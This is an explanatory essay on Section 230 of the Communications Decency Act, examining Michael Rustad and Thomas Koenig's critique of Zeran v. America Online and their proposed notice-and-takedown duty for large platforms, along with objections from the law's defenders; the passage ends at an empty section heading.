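# Michael Rustad and Thomas Koenig on Section 230: their critique and their notice-and-takedown proposal

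## What Section 230 says and why Rustad and Koenig think courts misread it

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a US federal law, protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. If a stranger posts a false accusation about someone on Facebook, the victim can sue the stranger but almost never Facebook, even if the company knew about the post and left it up. When Congress wrote the law, AOL, CompuServe and Prodigy were selling people their first access to email and message boards. Courts have since applied it to platforms such as search engines, auction sites, dating apps and social networks.

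Michael Rustad, a law professor at Suffolk University, and Thomas Koenig, a sociologist at Northeastern University, have criticised that case law for about two decades. In *Rebooting Cybertort Law* (2005), they argued that courts had extended the protection far beyond what Congress enacted. They renewed the argument in *The Case for a CDA Section 230 Notice-and-Takedown Duty* (2023), where they asked Congress to make platforms remove unlawful posts once a victim complains.

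### Publishers, distributors and conduits

Section 230 grew out of the law on defamation, a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Defamation is a tort, a civil wrong for which the victim can sue. Under the common law, which judges build up case by case, those who pass on another person's defamatory statement fall into three groups. Publishers, such as newspapers, are as liable as the author for what they print. Distributors, such as bookshops, libraries and newsstands, are liable only if they knew or had reason to know what they were passing on. Conduits, such as telephone companies, are almost never liable for what their users say.

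Two New York courts tried to fit online services into this scheme and reached different results. In Cubby v. CompuServe (1991), a gossip newsletter that CompuServe carried had attacked a rival publication. The federal court compared CompuServe to a bookshop because the company had no chance to review the newsletter before it appeared online. CompuServe was not liable because it had not known of the statements.

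Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy (1995) began when an anonymous user of Prodigy's "Money Talk" board accused an investment bank of criminal fraud in a share offering. Prodigy advertised itself as a family service and screened its boards for offensive material. The state trial court held that this editorial control made Prodigy a publisher. The parties settled while an appeal was pending, but online services could see from the ruling that moderating their boards exposed them to more liability than leaving them unmoderated.

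Congress responded with Section 230(c). Paragraph (c)(1) forbids courts to treat an online service or its users as the "publisher or speaker" of material that someone else supplied. The statute calls the service an "interactive computer service" and the supplier an "information content provider". Paragraph (c)(2) protects a service from liability for removing or otherwise restricting, in good faith, content it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that content.

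An information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content, so Section 230 does not protect a platform from liability for what it writes itself. The statute also overrides inconsistent state law, but it does not affect intellectual property law. In 2018, Congress added an exception for certain sex-trafficking claims.

### The argument that courts went too far

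Rustad and Koenig start from the wording of paragraph (c)(1), which mentions publishers and speakers but not distributors, although Cubby had drawn that distinction five years earlier. The congressional conference report names Stratton Oakmont, a ruling about publisher liability, as a decision the section was meant to overrule. On their reading, Congress gave Prodigy the same legal position CompuServe already had. A platform would not be liable for a user's post as a newspaper would, but it could still be liable, as a bookshop would, once it knew about the content.

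The Fourth Circuit, one of the federal appeals courts, rejected that reading in 1997. The case began when an anonymous AOL user advertised shirts with slogans celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing and told buyers to call "Ken" at the home number of Kenneth Zeran in Seattle. Zeran had nothing to do with the shirts, but he could not change his number because he ran a business from it. After an Oklahoma City radio host read the message on air and urged listeners to call, Zeran received a flood of death threats, and police watched his house. He was still getting about fifteen calls a day after a newspaper exposed the hoax and the station apologised.

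Zeran complained that AOL had been slow to remove the posts, had refused to print a retraction and had failed to screen out new ones. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Chief Judge Wilkinson held that Section 230 barred liability even after notice. He reasoned that only someone who publishes a statement can be liable for defamation, and that defamation law treats failing to remove another person's statement as publishing it. Distributor liability was therefore "merely a subset, or a species, of publisher liability", and (c)(1) barred both. He also made a separate argument about consequences, predicting how notice-based liability would affect online speech.

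Other courts followed, some reluctantly. In Blumenthal v. Drudge (1998), AOL paid the gossip columnist Matt Drudge $3,000 a month, promoted his column and kept the right to edit or remove it. Drudge falsely reported that Sidney Blumenthal, a White House aide, had a history of spousal abuse. The judge wrote that on "a clean slate" he would have sided with Blumenthal, but that Congress had made a different choice. The case is an odd one for Rustad and Koenig to rely on because, by their own account, AOL and Drudge promptly published a retraction, so a duty to act on notice might have added little.

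Courts then applied Section 230 beyond defamation. In *Doe v. America Online* (2001), a mother alleged that a man had lured her eleven-year-old son and two other boys into sexual acts, filmed them, and used AOL chat rooms to market the recordings. She sued AOL for negligence, alleging that it knew or should have known that people used its service this way. The Florida Supreme Court accepted that she was suing AOL as a distributor but still applied Section 230, though three judges dissented. Rustad and Koenig list other cases in which courts barred claims for invasion of privacy, emotional distress and misrepresentation. In one of them, *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014), a jury had awarded $338,000 to a teacher and cheerleader whom a gossip site mocked. The site's owner had picked the posts and added his own jibes. An appeals court overturned the verdict because he had not materially contributed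 to what made the posts defamatory.

Rustad and Koenig find one real exception to the broad immunity that courts have granted under Section 230. In Doe v. Internet Brands, two rapists used a networking site for models to find women and lure them to fake auditions. The plaintiff said that the site's owner knew about the scheme and failed to warn her. In its final 2016 opinion, the Ninth Circuit let the claim proceed because she was not asking the company to remove or edit anything a user had posted. The court took no view on whether she would win. The exception is narrow, and it would not have helped Zeran, whose complaint was about posts.

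### Why sue the platform at all

Rustad and Koenig begin the practical half of their argument with a used-car advertisement. In August 2004 one of them answered a Yahoo! advertisement for a Porsche Boxster priced at less than half its market value. Shortly before the agreed viewing, the seller wrote that he had rushed to France for his wife's heart operation and needed a ten per cent deposit. Rustad and Koenig point out that even if a victim had reported the seller, Yahoo! would have had no duty to take the advertisement down or warn anyone.

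People who commit fraud or abuse online are usually anonymous, broke or abroad, so a right to sue them is worth little. The platform is easy to find and can pay damages. It also holds the account records and can close the account. Law and economics scholars call such a party the least-cost avoider, and the usual argument is that it should be liable because it can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Rustad and Koenig also expect liability to push platforms to develop better tools against fraud and abuse.

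Much of this is persuasive when several buyers have reported a fraudulent car advertisement. It is less persuasive for a disputed accusation, because deleting the post costs nothing, while finding out whether it is true may cost a great deal. The 2005 article does not estimate either cost.

Rustad and Koenig audited court records and found 562 US internet-related cases from January 1992 to July 2004 in which a plaintiff won money or a court order. They sorted the cases by main legal claim. Intellectual property made up 58 per cent, mostly companies defending trademarks, domain names and copyrights. Contract disputes made up 13 per cent. Only 99 cases, or 18 per cent, were mainly about torts.

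The authors also looked separately at 143 "cybertort" cases, their word for civil wrongs committed online:

- Companies and other organisations were 58 per cent of the winners. Individuals were the largest single group, but they mostly beat other individuals: 28 of the 36 successful defamation suits were one person against another.
- Business torts and fraud accounted for 50 cases, and companies brought 36 of those.
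- Only four cases involved negligence or malpractice, the bread and butter of ordinary tort law.
- One consumer won against a company over an online commercial transaction in more than twelve years.

Rustad and Koenig write that in the first half of 2004 consumers filed more than 24,000 complaints about online fraud, with an average loss of $843, and that not one consumer won a remedy from an internet provider in a cybertort suit. A footnote in their article shows that the complaint figure, 24,505, was a projection by the National Consumers League. Auction complaints had fallen to a sixth of their old level after eBay removed a link to the League's fraud centre, so the League estimated how many it would have received if the link had stayed.

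The bigger problem is that the audit counts only wins, so it has no record of how many consumers sued a platform and lost, or why. It can show that successful suits were rare, but not that Section 230 made them rare. Rustad and Koenig themselves also blame defendants nobody could find, the lack of physical injury in most online harm, and legal costs, which would keep most people from hiring a lawyer over $843 under any liability rule.

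### Did Congress mean to keep distributor liability?

Many lawyers have also thought that courts misread Section 230. Jae Hong Lee's *Batzel v. Smith & Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2004) argued that courts had generally misread the scope of the immunity. The FindLaw commentary *Zeran v. AOL* objected that Wilkinson had found a broad free-speech purpose in an Act that Congress passed to encourage the screening of adult content.

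Justice Clarence Thomas took up the argument in 2020, when the Supreme Court declined to hear Malwarebytes v. Enigma Software Group. He noted that Congress wrote "shall be held liable" in (c)(2), so it knew how to grant outright immunity and chose other words in (c)(1). He added that another section of the same Act created liability based on knowledge, by punishing people who knowingly displayed indecent material to children, and that it would be strange for Congress to abolish such liability in Section 230 without saying so. In 2024 he dissented, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, when the Court declined to hear Doe v. Snap, a suit by a student whose teacher had groomed him over Snapchat. These opinions don't bind any court, but they show that the textual argument has serious support.

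A federal appeals court narrowed Section 230 immunity that year. In Anderson v. TikTok, the mother of a ten-year-old who died attempting a "blackout challenge" sued over videos TikTok had recommended to her daughter. The Third Circuit held that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect them. This reasoning differs considerably from Rustad and Koenig's position because it depends on who was speaking, not on whether anyone had given notice. Only Judge Paul Matey, writing separately, adopted something close to the distributor reading.

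Nearly every court that has faced the question has disagreed with Rustad and Koenig. In 2005 they hoped a California case might reshape the field. An intermediate court had ruled that an alternative-health practitioner who reposted an attack on two doctors could be liable as a distributor. The California Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006). It followed *Zeran*, warned that distributor liability "would have a dramatic impact" on providers, and left any change to Congress.

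In their 2023 article, Rustad and Koenig also quote a 2002 congressional report which states that courts "have correctly interpreted" Section 230(c) and that the provision was aimed at claims such as negligence, but they do not respond to it. The report is weak evidence of what a different Congress meant in 1996, and judges usually give such later statements little weight. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the view that courts defied Congress. When Congress amended the section in 2018, it again left Zeran in place.

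To my mind the purpose of the law gives Zeran its best support.

According to FindLaw, the trial judge in the case reasoned that keeping distributor liability would undermine Congress's aim of encouraging services to monitor content. A service that monitors its boards learns what is on them, and under the common-law test that knowledge exposes it to liability. Services that monitor content would again face more legal risk than those that don't, which is the result Congress set out to undo after Stratton Oakmont. Rustad and Koenig partly concede the point. Their proposed rule requires actual notice and drops the common law's "reason to know" because they fear that the broader test would force platforms to monitor everything.

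Skorup and Huddleston (2019) challenge the history in *The Erosion of Publisher Liability in American Law*, written for the Mercatus Center, a policy research centre at George Mason University. They argue that courts had been reducing the liability of publishers and distributors for more than sixty years before 1996. In 1933 the Florida Supreme Court held that a newspaper reprinting a news-agency dispatch was liable only if it had been careless. A Pennsylvania court excused NBC when a performer called a hotel "rotten" live on air. In 1992 a federal court treated local CBS stations as conduits for a national programme, although they could have cut it. On their account, Section 230 only sped up a change that judges would have made anyway.

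The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that most of these decisions replaced automatic liability with liability for fault. Ignoring a known defamatory post is a kind of fault. Skorup and Huddleston themselves cite a 1952 California case in which a tavern could be liable for leaving a defamatory message on its bathroom wall after it had reason to know of it. That sounds like Rustad and Koenig's rule and supports their account of what the common law required. But the court described the tavern's failure to act as republication, which is Wilkinson's point about the word "publisher", so the case also weakens Rustad and Koenig's argument about what the statute's wording covers.

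### The case of the filmed athletes

The most sympathetic victims Rustad and Koenig describe are college athletes who were filmed with hidden cameras in locker rooms and showers. The people who sold the tapes online ignored the athletes' lawsuit and disappeared, and nobody expects to collect the award of more than $500 million. The athletes also sued GTE, which had hosted the sellers' websites. Both articles report that the Seventh Circuit ruled against the athletes because of Section 230.

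The trial court in *Doe v. GTE Corporation* had relied on Section 230, but Judge Easterbrook (2003) upheld the result on other grounds. The athletes' federal wiretapping claim failed because the statute covered people who intercept or disclose communications, not those who assist them. Their main state-law claim was "negligent entrustment", the rule that can make someone liable for lending a car to an incompetent driver. Easterbrook answered that GTE had sold a service and had not lent anyone equipment. The athletes could cite no state law that required a web host to investigate its customers and cut off the harmful ones, and landlords and the Postal Service had no such duty either.

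He therefore left the meaning of Section 230(c) undecided, though he made his doubts about Zeran clear. Precautions cost money, so a host that is immune whether or not it takes them will take none. He thought this an odd result for a provision headed "Protection for 'Good Samaritan' blocking and screening". He suggested that (c)(1) might merely define who qualifies for the protection in (c)(2), or might bar only claims such as defamation that depend on treating the host as a publisher. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2003) correctly described these remarks as dicta, meaning comments that did not decide the case. The EFF, a digital-rights group that defends Section 230, makes the same mistake as the law's critics by classifying the case as one where the section applied.

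The opinion thus supports Rustad and Koenig's reading of the statute more than they acknowledge, but it weakens their example. Restoring distributor liability would not have helped the athletes, because they never claimed defamation. On the arguments they made, they would have lost the appeal even if Section 230 did not exist. They needed a law that placed a duty on the host, and Easterbrook wrote that Congress was free to pass one within the limits of the First Amendment.

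## How the proposed takedown duty would work, step by step

Rustad and Koenig have asked Congress for such a duty since 2005, and their 2023 article contains the fourth version of their proposal. All four versions borrow from section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the 1998 US law that lets copyright owners demand the removal of copied material from websites. They also borrow from European law, at first the e-Commerce Directive of 2000 and later the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022. Under both the American and European rules, a service that stores users' material is protected from liability only if it promptly removes unlawful material once it knows about it. Lawyers call this conditional protection a safe harbor.

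### From every provider to the largest platforms

Rustad and Koenig's 2005 version was the broadest, covering online services of every size and applying to torts, crimes and intellectual property infringement. Anyone whose content a service had removed could ask a federal court to restore it. Edward Harrington, a federal judge who read a draft, warned that hearings on these requests might overwhelm the courts. Rustad and Koenig answered that most complaints would concern obvious wrongs, and that a database search had found only five court decisions discussing DMCA takedowns since 1998.

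During the pandemic, Rustad and Koenig asked for much less than they had before. Their short post *Deterring Viral Pandemics of COVID-19 Misinformation* (2020) proposed a duty to remove dangerous falsehoods about COVID-19 and similar threats after a regulator or a direct victim complained. *Creating a Public Health Disinformation Exception to CDA Section 230* (2021) then set out a detailed procedure. Websites, blogs and social networks of any size would have to comply, while access providers, web hosts and search engines would keep their full immunity. Rustad and Koenig chose website operators because those operators are best placed to act on a complaint. They added that Congress could later extend the rule to terrorist content, harassment and pornography posted without consent.

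The 2023 version makes that extension, but only for the largest platforms. Rustad and Koenig argue that companies such as Google and Facebook no longer need a protection that Congress designed for fledgling businesses, and they cite the European Commission's view that very large platforms pose the greatest dangers. That is a good reason to include large platforms, but it does not explain why a smaller site that ignores a victim should keep its immunity. In 2021, Rustad and Koenig thought that small sites could not afford to monitor everything users posted, but they still expected those sites to answer complaints.

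### Who would have to comply

Matthew Herrick's case shows why the size threshold matters. His former boyfriend impersonated him on Grindr, a dating app used mostly by gay and bisexual men, and sent strangers who expected sex to his home and workplace. According to Herrick, more than 1,400 men came in ten months. He complained to Grindr about fifty times and received only automated replies. He sued Grindr, and in 2019 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of his case, mainly because of Section 230. Rustad and Koenig list malicious fake dating profiles among the harms that platforms can now ignore, so Herrick is the kind of victim they want to help.

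Rustad and Koenig's proposed duty would almost certainly not apply to Grindr. They take the idea of a "gatekeeper" from the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for very large technology companies. Their comparison table defines a gatekeeper as a platform that targets at least 50 million US users, but a footnote to the table puts the figure at 100 million. Grindr had about 13.3 million monthly users worldwide in 2023, according to Statista's Tiago Bianchi, and Stock Analysis' *Grindr Inc. (GRND)* puts the 2024 average at 14.25 million. Even if all of them had been American, Grindr would have fallen far short of either threshold.

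The revenue test has a similar problem. The table sets a minimum of 65 million euros a year, well below Grindr's 2023 revenue of about $260 million. But the European proposal that Rustad and Koenig quote elsewhere in the article required 6.5 billion euros of annual turnover in Europe or a market value of 65 billion. The table's figure seems to be a mistaken combination of those two numbers. Yet Twitter, which they repeatedly name as a gatekeeper, would fall below the corrected revenue threshold, since its worldwide revenue was only about $5 billion in 2021.

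They also allow for a "case-by-case assessment", which might bring in a smaller company, but they do not say what would justify this, and they write that the duty "only targets immense entities". Small and medium-sized companies would need a complaint mechanism but would not have the detailed obligations. Grindr already had a way to complain, which Herrick had used about fifty times.

Most of the other victims in their articles would fare no better:

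- The gossip site in Jones v. Dirty World and the models' networking site in Doe v. Internet Brands were niche businesses, nowhere near the scale of Google or Facebook.
- GTE, which the filmed athletes sued, was a web host. The 2023 proposal uses the DSA's definition of an online platform, which covers services that spread users' material to the public and leaves out ordinary web hosting.
- Prodigy had about two million subscribers at the time of Stratton Oakmont. Even AOL peaked at fewer than 30 million US subscriptions, although one subscription could serve a whole household.

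Yahoo!, which carried the fraudulent Porsche advertisement, was probably large enough to be covered, and so is Amazon, which the 2023 article discusses at length over defective products. But a law that leaves out Herrick, and probably Kenneth Zeran, is a poor match for the cases Rustad and Koenig use to argue for it. Their 2021 version, which had no size threshold, would be a better starting point.

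### Making a complaint

If Congress lowered the threshold enough to include Grindr, Herrick could complain because he is the "direct victim" of the fake profiles. The direct-victim requirement follows the DMCA, under which the copyright owner or the owner's agent must send the notice. Under the DSA, by contrast, anyone may report illegal content.

Allowing only direct victims to send notices keeps out busybodies, but it works poorly for some of the content Rustad and Koenig want removed, such as false COVID-19 cures and incitement to terrorism. It is hard to identify a direct victim before somebody has taken the cure or carried out an attack. In 2021 they also let government agents send notices. In 2023 they instead require gatekeepers to obey court orders and federal regulators, but they don't specify which regulator would have this power.

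Herrick's notice would have to be in writing, on paper or electronically, and include:

- the exact location of the content;
- the reasons why it amounts to an ongoing tort, meaning a wrong that continues for as long as the content stays online;
- his contact details; and
- a statement that he believes in good faith that the content is unlawful.

The location, contact details and good-faith statement all appear in section 512. The demand for specific reasons is closer to Article 16 of the DSA, which requires an explanation of why the content is illegal. In 2005 and 2021, Rustad and Koenig wanted complainants to vouch for the facts in a notice under penalty of perjury, but their 2023 text requires only good faith. The DMCA's perjury clause is narrower than either earlier proposal, since it covers only the complainant's claim to act for the copyright owner.

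Having to give the exact location could be a serious obstacle for Herrick. A profile inside a phone app may have no web address to copy, and an impersonator can delete one profile and open another, so he might have to send a new notice each time. He most needed a rule against repeat offenders. To qualify for the DMCA's safe harbor, a service must have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers. Rustad and Koenig proposed in 2005 to extend this requirement to people who repeatedly defame others or invade their privacy, and their 2021 version required websites to have a policy on repeated postings of the same content. In 2023 they quoted the DMCA's requirement but never clearly said that it would apply to torts.

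### What the platform must know

Under section 512, a service must act if it knows that particular material infringes copyright, receives a proper notice, or is aware of facts that make the infringement apparent. Courts call the last of these "red-flag" knowledge. The DSA applies a similar test to claims for damages.

Rustad and Koenig reject red-flag knowledge when they set out their procedure, and again in their table. They had explained why in 2021, calling the test "indeterminate" and saying it leads to litigation over what a platform knew and when. Yet in the conclusion of the 2023 article, they require a gatekeeper to act if it is "aware of facts or circumstances from which infringing activity is apparent", which is the DMCA's wording of the red-flag test. The passage refers to "infringing activity" and to notices under section 512, so they probably carried it over from copyright law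 without adapting it.

The discrepancy matters because a red-flag test would again make moderation legally risky, as Stratton Oakmont did. The 2005 version had the same defect, since a service had to act on any unlawful material it discovered, even before anyone complained. Requiring notice is therefore the better rule, although a platform could then knowingly leave a fake profile up until the victim found it.

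Rustad and Koenig also assume that a notice proves more than it does. A platform that receives one learns only that someone has made an accusation, which may be false. Grindr could have compared Herrick's photographs with the profiles and asked him for identification. Prodigy would have found it much harder to check the accusation against Stratton Oakmont, because a moderator in 1994 could not have known that the bank's founders would later plead guilty to securities fraud. Under Article 16 of the DSA, a notice gives a platform knowledge only if a careful company could see that the content was illegal without a detailed legal examination. Rustad and Koenig's proposal would be better with the same condition.

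Rustad and Koenig would not require platforms to monitor what users post, partly because they fear that monitoring would lead companies to delete anything questionable. The DMCA and the DSA contain the same limit. Rustad and Koenig describe the European rule correctly, but their citation is out of date. They trace the rule to Article 15 of the e-Commerce Directive, which they say remains in force, but a passage they quote earlier in their paper explains that the DSA deletes that article and reproduces its content.

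### Removal and putback

After receiving a valid notice, the platform must remove the content or block access to it "expeditiously", a word taken from section 512. The 2023 article sets no deadline. The person who posted the content can then ask the platform to restore it, a step known as putback.

Under the DMCA, a poster can contest a removal by sending a counter-notice that gives a name and address and accepts the authority of a federal court. The service must restore the material after ten to fourteen business days unless the complainant has gone to court, and it does not have to decide who is right. Under the DSA, the platform must give the poster its reasons for the removal. All but the smallest platforms must also offer a free internal appeal, and they cannot decide it by automated means alone. The poster can also turn to an independent dispute body or a court.

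Rustad and Koenig describe two ways of handling a counter-notice, and it is unclear which they have in mind. In the 2021 version, the website would judge the counter-notice and could ask a federal court to rule if it could not resolve the dispute. A footnote suggests that the website would probably have twelve to twenty-four hours to respond. In the 2023 version, content creators could "order the put back" of material that the First Amendment protects, and could appeal to a federal court. The 2023 article gives no timetable and does not say who would decide the difficult question of whether the First Amendment applies.

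The choice would have mattered to Herrick. Under the DMCA's rules, his former boyfriend could have had a profile restored by insisting that it was genuine, and Herrick would have had to sue to keep it down. But the boyfriend would first have had to identify himself and accept a court's jurisdiction, which most impersonators would rather avoid. A platform that judged the dispute itself could act faster, but it would have to make more decisions that it is badly placed to make.

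### Penalties for abusive complaints

Because complainants could misuse the power to force removals, Rustad and Koenig would let content creators sue over frivolous notices. A creator could recover actual losses, but not damages for pain and suffering. A court could sometimes add punitive damages, set partly according to the complainant's wealth. In 2005, Rustad and Koenig also wanted abusive complainants to compensate the service provider.

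They present this as an improvement on existing law. In their table, they wrongly describe abusive notices as "not addressed in the DMCA". Under section 512(f), anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing is liable for damages, including costs and lawyers' fees. Rustad and Koenig quoted this provision in 2005 and described it again in 2021. They could fairly have called it weak. In their 2021 article, they quote the law professor Eric Goldman, who calls the bad faith it requires "nearly impossible" to prove. They also wrote there that they would change the test, but they did not make clear what the new one would be.

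The table also lists no remedy for frivolous complaints in EU law, which is partly right. The DSA does not give the poster a specific claim for damages against an abusive complainant, but Article 23 requires platforms to warn people who frequently send plainly unfounded notices and then temporarily stop processing their notices. The Commission's 2020 draft, which the authors cite, had the same rule in a different article.

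More basically, the table wrongly claims that neither the e-Commerce Directive nor the DSA contains a safe harbor. Article 6 of the DSA is a safe harbor for hosting services, and Rustad and Koenig quote the directive's equivalent provision in full. Graeme Dinwoodie, writing for Jotwell in 2025, describes the directive's system as broadly similar to the DMCA's and notes that it extends beyond copyright. The mistake makes Rustad and Koenig's proposal look weaker than it is, since Europe has long applied a similar rule to many kinds of illegal content.

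### What follows if the platform does nothing

A platform that loses its immunity is not automatically liable, as Dinwoodie points out in his review of Michael Goodyear's *Common Law Notice-and-Takedown* (2025). If Congress removed that immunity, a victim would still have to show that the platform had committed a recognised legal wrong. Similarly, under European law, a host that loses its safe harbor is liable only if national law makes it so, although regulators can also fine platforms that neglect their duties under the Digital Services Act.

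Goodyear's survey of 45 large platforms shows that takedown systems can develop without a statutory safe harbor. Section 230 does not cover trademark claims, and the DMCA's safe harbor covers only copyright, yet the platforms had built takedown systems for trademarks, many with counter-notices. They did so because courts can hold a platform liable for helping sellers it knows to be infringing. A takedown law without that threat of liability would give platforms little reason to comply.

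In defamation cases, the common-law rule on distributors already creates that threat, and Zeran could rely on it if Congress lifted the immunity after notice. Herrick is in a weaker position because he sued mainly over negligence and the app's defective design, and he would have needed to show that Grindr owed him a duty to act.

Two recent Supreme Court decisions make it harder to base such a duty on knowledge alone. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a US anti-terrorism law. They argued that the companies knew the group was using their services and did too little to remove it. The Court unanimously held that this did not amount to aiding and abetting the attack. Because the Court relied on common-law principles, its reasoning could also apply to cases that don't involve terrorism.

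Cox v. Sony (2026) is even closer to Rustad and Koenig's plan because it began with copyright notices. Cox, an internet access provider, had received more than 163,000 of them, and a jury ordered it to pay $1 billion (Harness IP, *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs*, 2026). The Supreme Court reversed. Crouch explains in *Knowledge Isn’t Enough* (2026) that a provider is not liable merely because it keeps serving customers it knows are infringing. It must have intended the infringement, as shown by encouraging it or selling a service tailored to it. Justice Thomas wrote for seven justices, and Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed with the result but argued that other forms of secondary liability should remain available, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

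Neither decision abolishes distributor liability for defamation, which is a separate rule. Cox sold internet connections and did not host the music, so a platform that stores unlawful posts may be in a different position. Still, the rulings show that Rustad and Koenig cannot just copy section 512 and leave the rest to the courts. Section 512 protects companies from liability that arises elsewhere in copyright law. For many of the torts on their list, a platform that merely fails to act may have no equivalent liability.

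Congress could solve this by creating the liability itself. Rustad and Koenig seem to want that, since they call for a "nondelegable duty" to remove unlawful content and write that platforms would be "secondarily liable" for failing to do so. They do not set out what a victim would have to prove or which losses the platform would have to cover. Their 2021 article is more specific. A victim of false health information would have to show that:

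- the website knew the information was false;
- substantial public harm was foreseeable;
- the posting directly caused such harm; and
- people became ill or died because they relied on it.

These conditions are demanding, and they do not fit Herrick, who was harmed because other people relied on false information, not because he did. A law for cases like his would need to make a platform liable for harm that occurs after it receives a valid notice and fails to act within a reasonable time. It would also need to specify whether the platform has a defence if it investigated honestly but reached the wrong answer.

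## What defenders of Section 230 say would go wrong

At least one defender of Section 230 has answered Rustad and Koenig directly. Holland's *In Defense of Online Intermediary Immunity* (2008) argues that their 2005 article exaggerated how much harm goes unpunished and that a takedown duty's drawbacks would outweigh its benefits. Other defenders argue against platform liability in general, so some of their objections apply only partly to the 2023 proposal.

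Holland thought that victims could usually trace the people who had wronged them, since almost everything online leaves a record that a court can order a company to hand over. He added that platforms have commercial reasons to deal with abuse even when the law does not require them to. Herrick's case is awkward for both sides. He knew who was impersonating him, but strangers still came to his door. Yet the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that published a defence of Section 230 in 2026, says that several other platforms removed the fake profiles although no law required it. Grindr did not remove them, and a legal duty matters most for a platform that ignores complaints its competitors would act on.

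### Would platforms delete too much?

The best-known objection comes from Chief Judge Wilkinson's opinion in Zeran. He reasoned that if platforms were liable after notice, they would have to investigate each complaint quickly and make a legal judgment. A platform could be sued for keeping a post but not for removing it, so it would have a "natural incentive simply to remove messages upon notification". Anyone who disliked a post could exploit this incentive just by complaining. In *Reasonableness as Censorship*, Armijo (2020) makes the same point in financial terms, arguing that a single post earns a platform almost nothing, while a lawsuit over it could be expensive.

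Rustad and Koenig accept part of this reasoning when they reject a duty to monitor, but they don't explain why a platform would worry less about liability after a complaint. They rely instead on putback (restoring removed content), damages for frivolous notices, and an exclusion for speech on matters of public concern.

Copyright law offers some evidence, because American platforms have handled DMCA takedown notices since 1998. Holland quotes a 2006 study by Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter, who found that people commonly used the notices to gain an advantage over competitors and "to stifle criticism, commentary and fair use".

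Urban later ran a larger study with Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016). They checked by hand a random sample of about 1,800 removal requests, drawn from more than 108 million sent over six months. In 4.2 per cent, the material plainly did not match the work the sender claimed to own. At that rate, the full set would contain about 4.5 million such requests. About 28 per cent raised other doubts, for instance because the use might have been lawful or the notice was too vague. Rustad and Koenig cite the study, but only to describe the DMCA procedure.

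These figures can't be applied directly to defamation or privacy complaints. Nearly all the requests in the sample went to Google's search engine, and companies had generated most of them automatically. A doubtful request may also turn out to be valid. More importantly, the sample shows what senders asked for, while Wilkinson predicts how platforms would respond. The researchers also interviewed services about their responses, and some said they removed material when they were unsure because they feared damages. The services also said that users rarely sent counter-notices, which is a problem for a proposal that relies on putback to correct mistakes.

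The Cato Institute points to the sex-trafficking exception that Congress added to Section 230 in 2018. It says platforms responded by removing sex education and conversations in which sex workers warned each other about dangerous clients, and that some sites closed altogether. Rustad and Koenig's rule should do less damage because a platform would be liable only for specific posts that someone had reported, so it could keep a discussion board open and wait for complaints.

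Wilkinson was probably right that a takedown duty would lead platforms to remove some lawful speech. The evidence doesn't show how much, and the amount probably depends on the kind of content. A wrongly removed song can usually be found elsewhere, but a warning about a crooked business may be the only one.

### Accusations a platform cannot check

A platform that receives a copyright notice can often compare the upload with the original, though it may still not know whether the user had a licence. But if a former employee writes that a restaurant owner stole wages, the platform cannot tell from the post whether the accusation is true. It would need payroll records and witnesses.

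Armijo also doubted that automated moderation could handle content as dependent on context as defamation. He noted that Facebook's tools had caught only 38 per cent of the hate speech the company identified in early 2018. Software has since become much better at understanding text, but it cannot establish whether an alleged event happened just by reading the accusation.

Rustad and Koenig would require a notice to give specific reasons, which would help a platform reject complaints that plainly make no sense. This would not help much when both sides give plausible accounts, so the takedown duty they propose is easier to defend for hidden-camera videos and fake profiles than for contested claims of fact.

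Armijo also questions whether the common law makes a property owner liable for failing to remove someone else's words. In Scott v. Hull (1970), an Ohio court held that the owners of a building were not liable for defamatory graffiti on their wall, even after the victim had told them about it. The court required a positive act of publication, and the owners had only failed to act. The court in the 1952 California tavern case reached the opposite conclusion. So if Congress only restored distributor liability, some courts might still hold that leaving a post online was not enough to make a platform liable, which is another reason for Congress to spell out the liability itself.

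### Looking away, and the cost of lawsuits

The Cato Institute argues that the rule in Cubby rewarded ignorance, because a service that never looked could say it had not known. Holland warned that a "should have known" standard could push platforms to patrol for harmful content and remove too much.

This is a serious objection to Rustad and Koenig's 2005 version and to the stray "red-flag" wording in their 2023 conclusion. It is much weaker against a rule that depends only on a victim's notice, because a platform would then gain nothing by not looking at its own boards.

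Defenders also worry about the cost of being sued, even by people who would lose. The Cato Institute estimates that a motion to dismiss a case at the start usually costs $15,000 to $40,000, and sometimes $80,000. If the case continues through the exchange of evidence and a trial, the bill can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. Eric Goldman, whom Armijo quotes, says that Section 230 spares start-ups from copying Google's and Facebook's expensive moderation systems or raising extra money for lawsuits before they launch.

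The institute also cites a 2019 study by Mike Masnick, founder of the technology site Techdirt. He found that 28 per cent of social media start-ups succeeded, compared with just under 8 per cent of digital music start-ups, which operate under the DMCA. Rustad and Koenig want to borrow the DMCA's procedure. But music companies usually have to buy licences from record labels, and that expense could cause many of them to fail whatever the takedown rules are.

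Rustad and Koenig's 2023 proposal largely avoids the cost objection because it applies only to the largest companies, and a company like Alphabet can afford an $80,000 motion. Armijo's fear that new duties would entrench the biggest companies also has little force against a duty that only those companies bear. But removing the size threshold, so that the duty reached services like Grindr, would bring the cost objection back. A lower threshold that covered Grindr but not a volunteer's message board would be a reasonable compromise.

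Courts are already making Section 230 less effective at keeping legal bills down. Masnick reports in Techdirt's *section 230* coverage that the Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2026 that the section is a defence against liability and does not give platforms immunity from suit. If a trial judge refuses to dismiss a case under Section 230, the platform must now usually finish the case before it can appeal that decision. Masnick, who strongly opposes the ruling, says it allows more than 3,000 lawsuits against social media companies to go ahead.

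### The exclusion for matters of public concern

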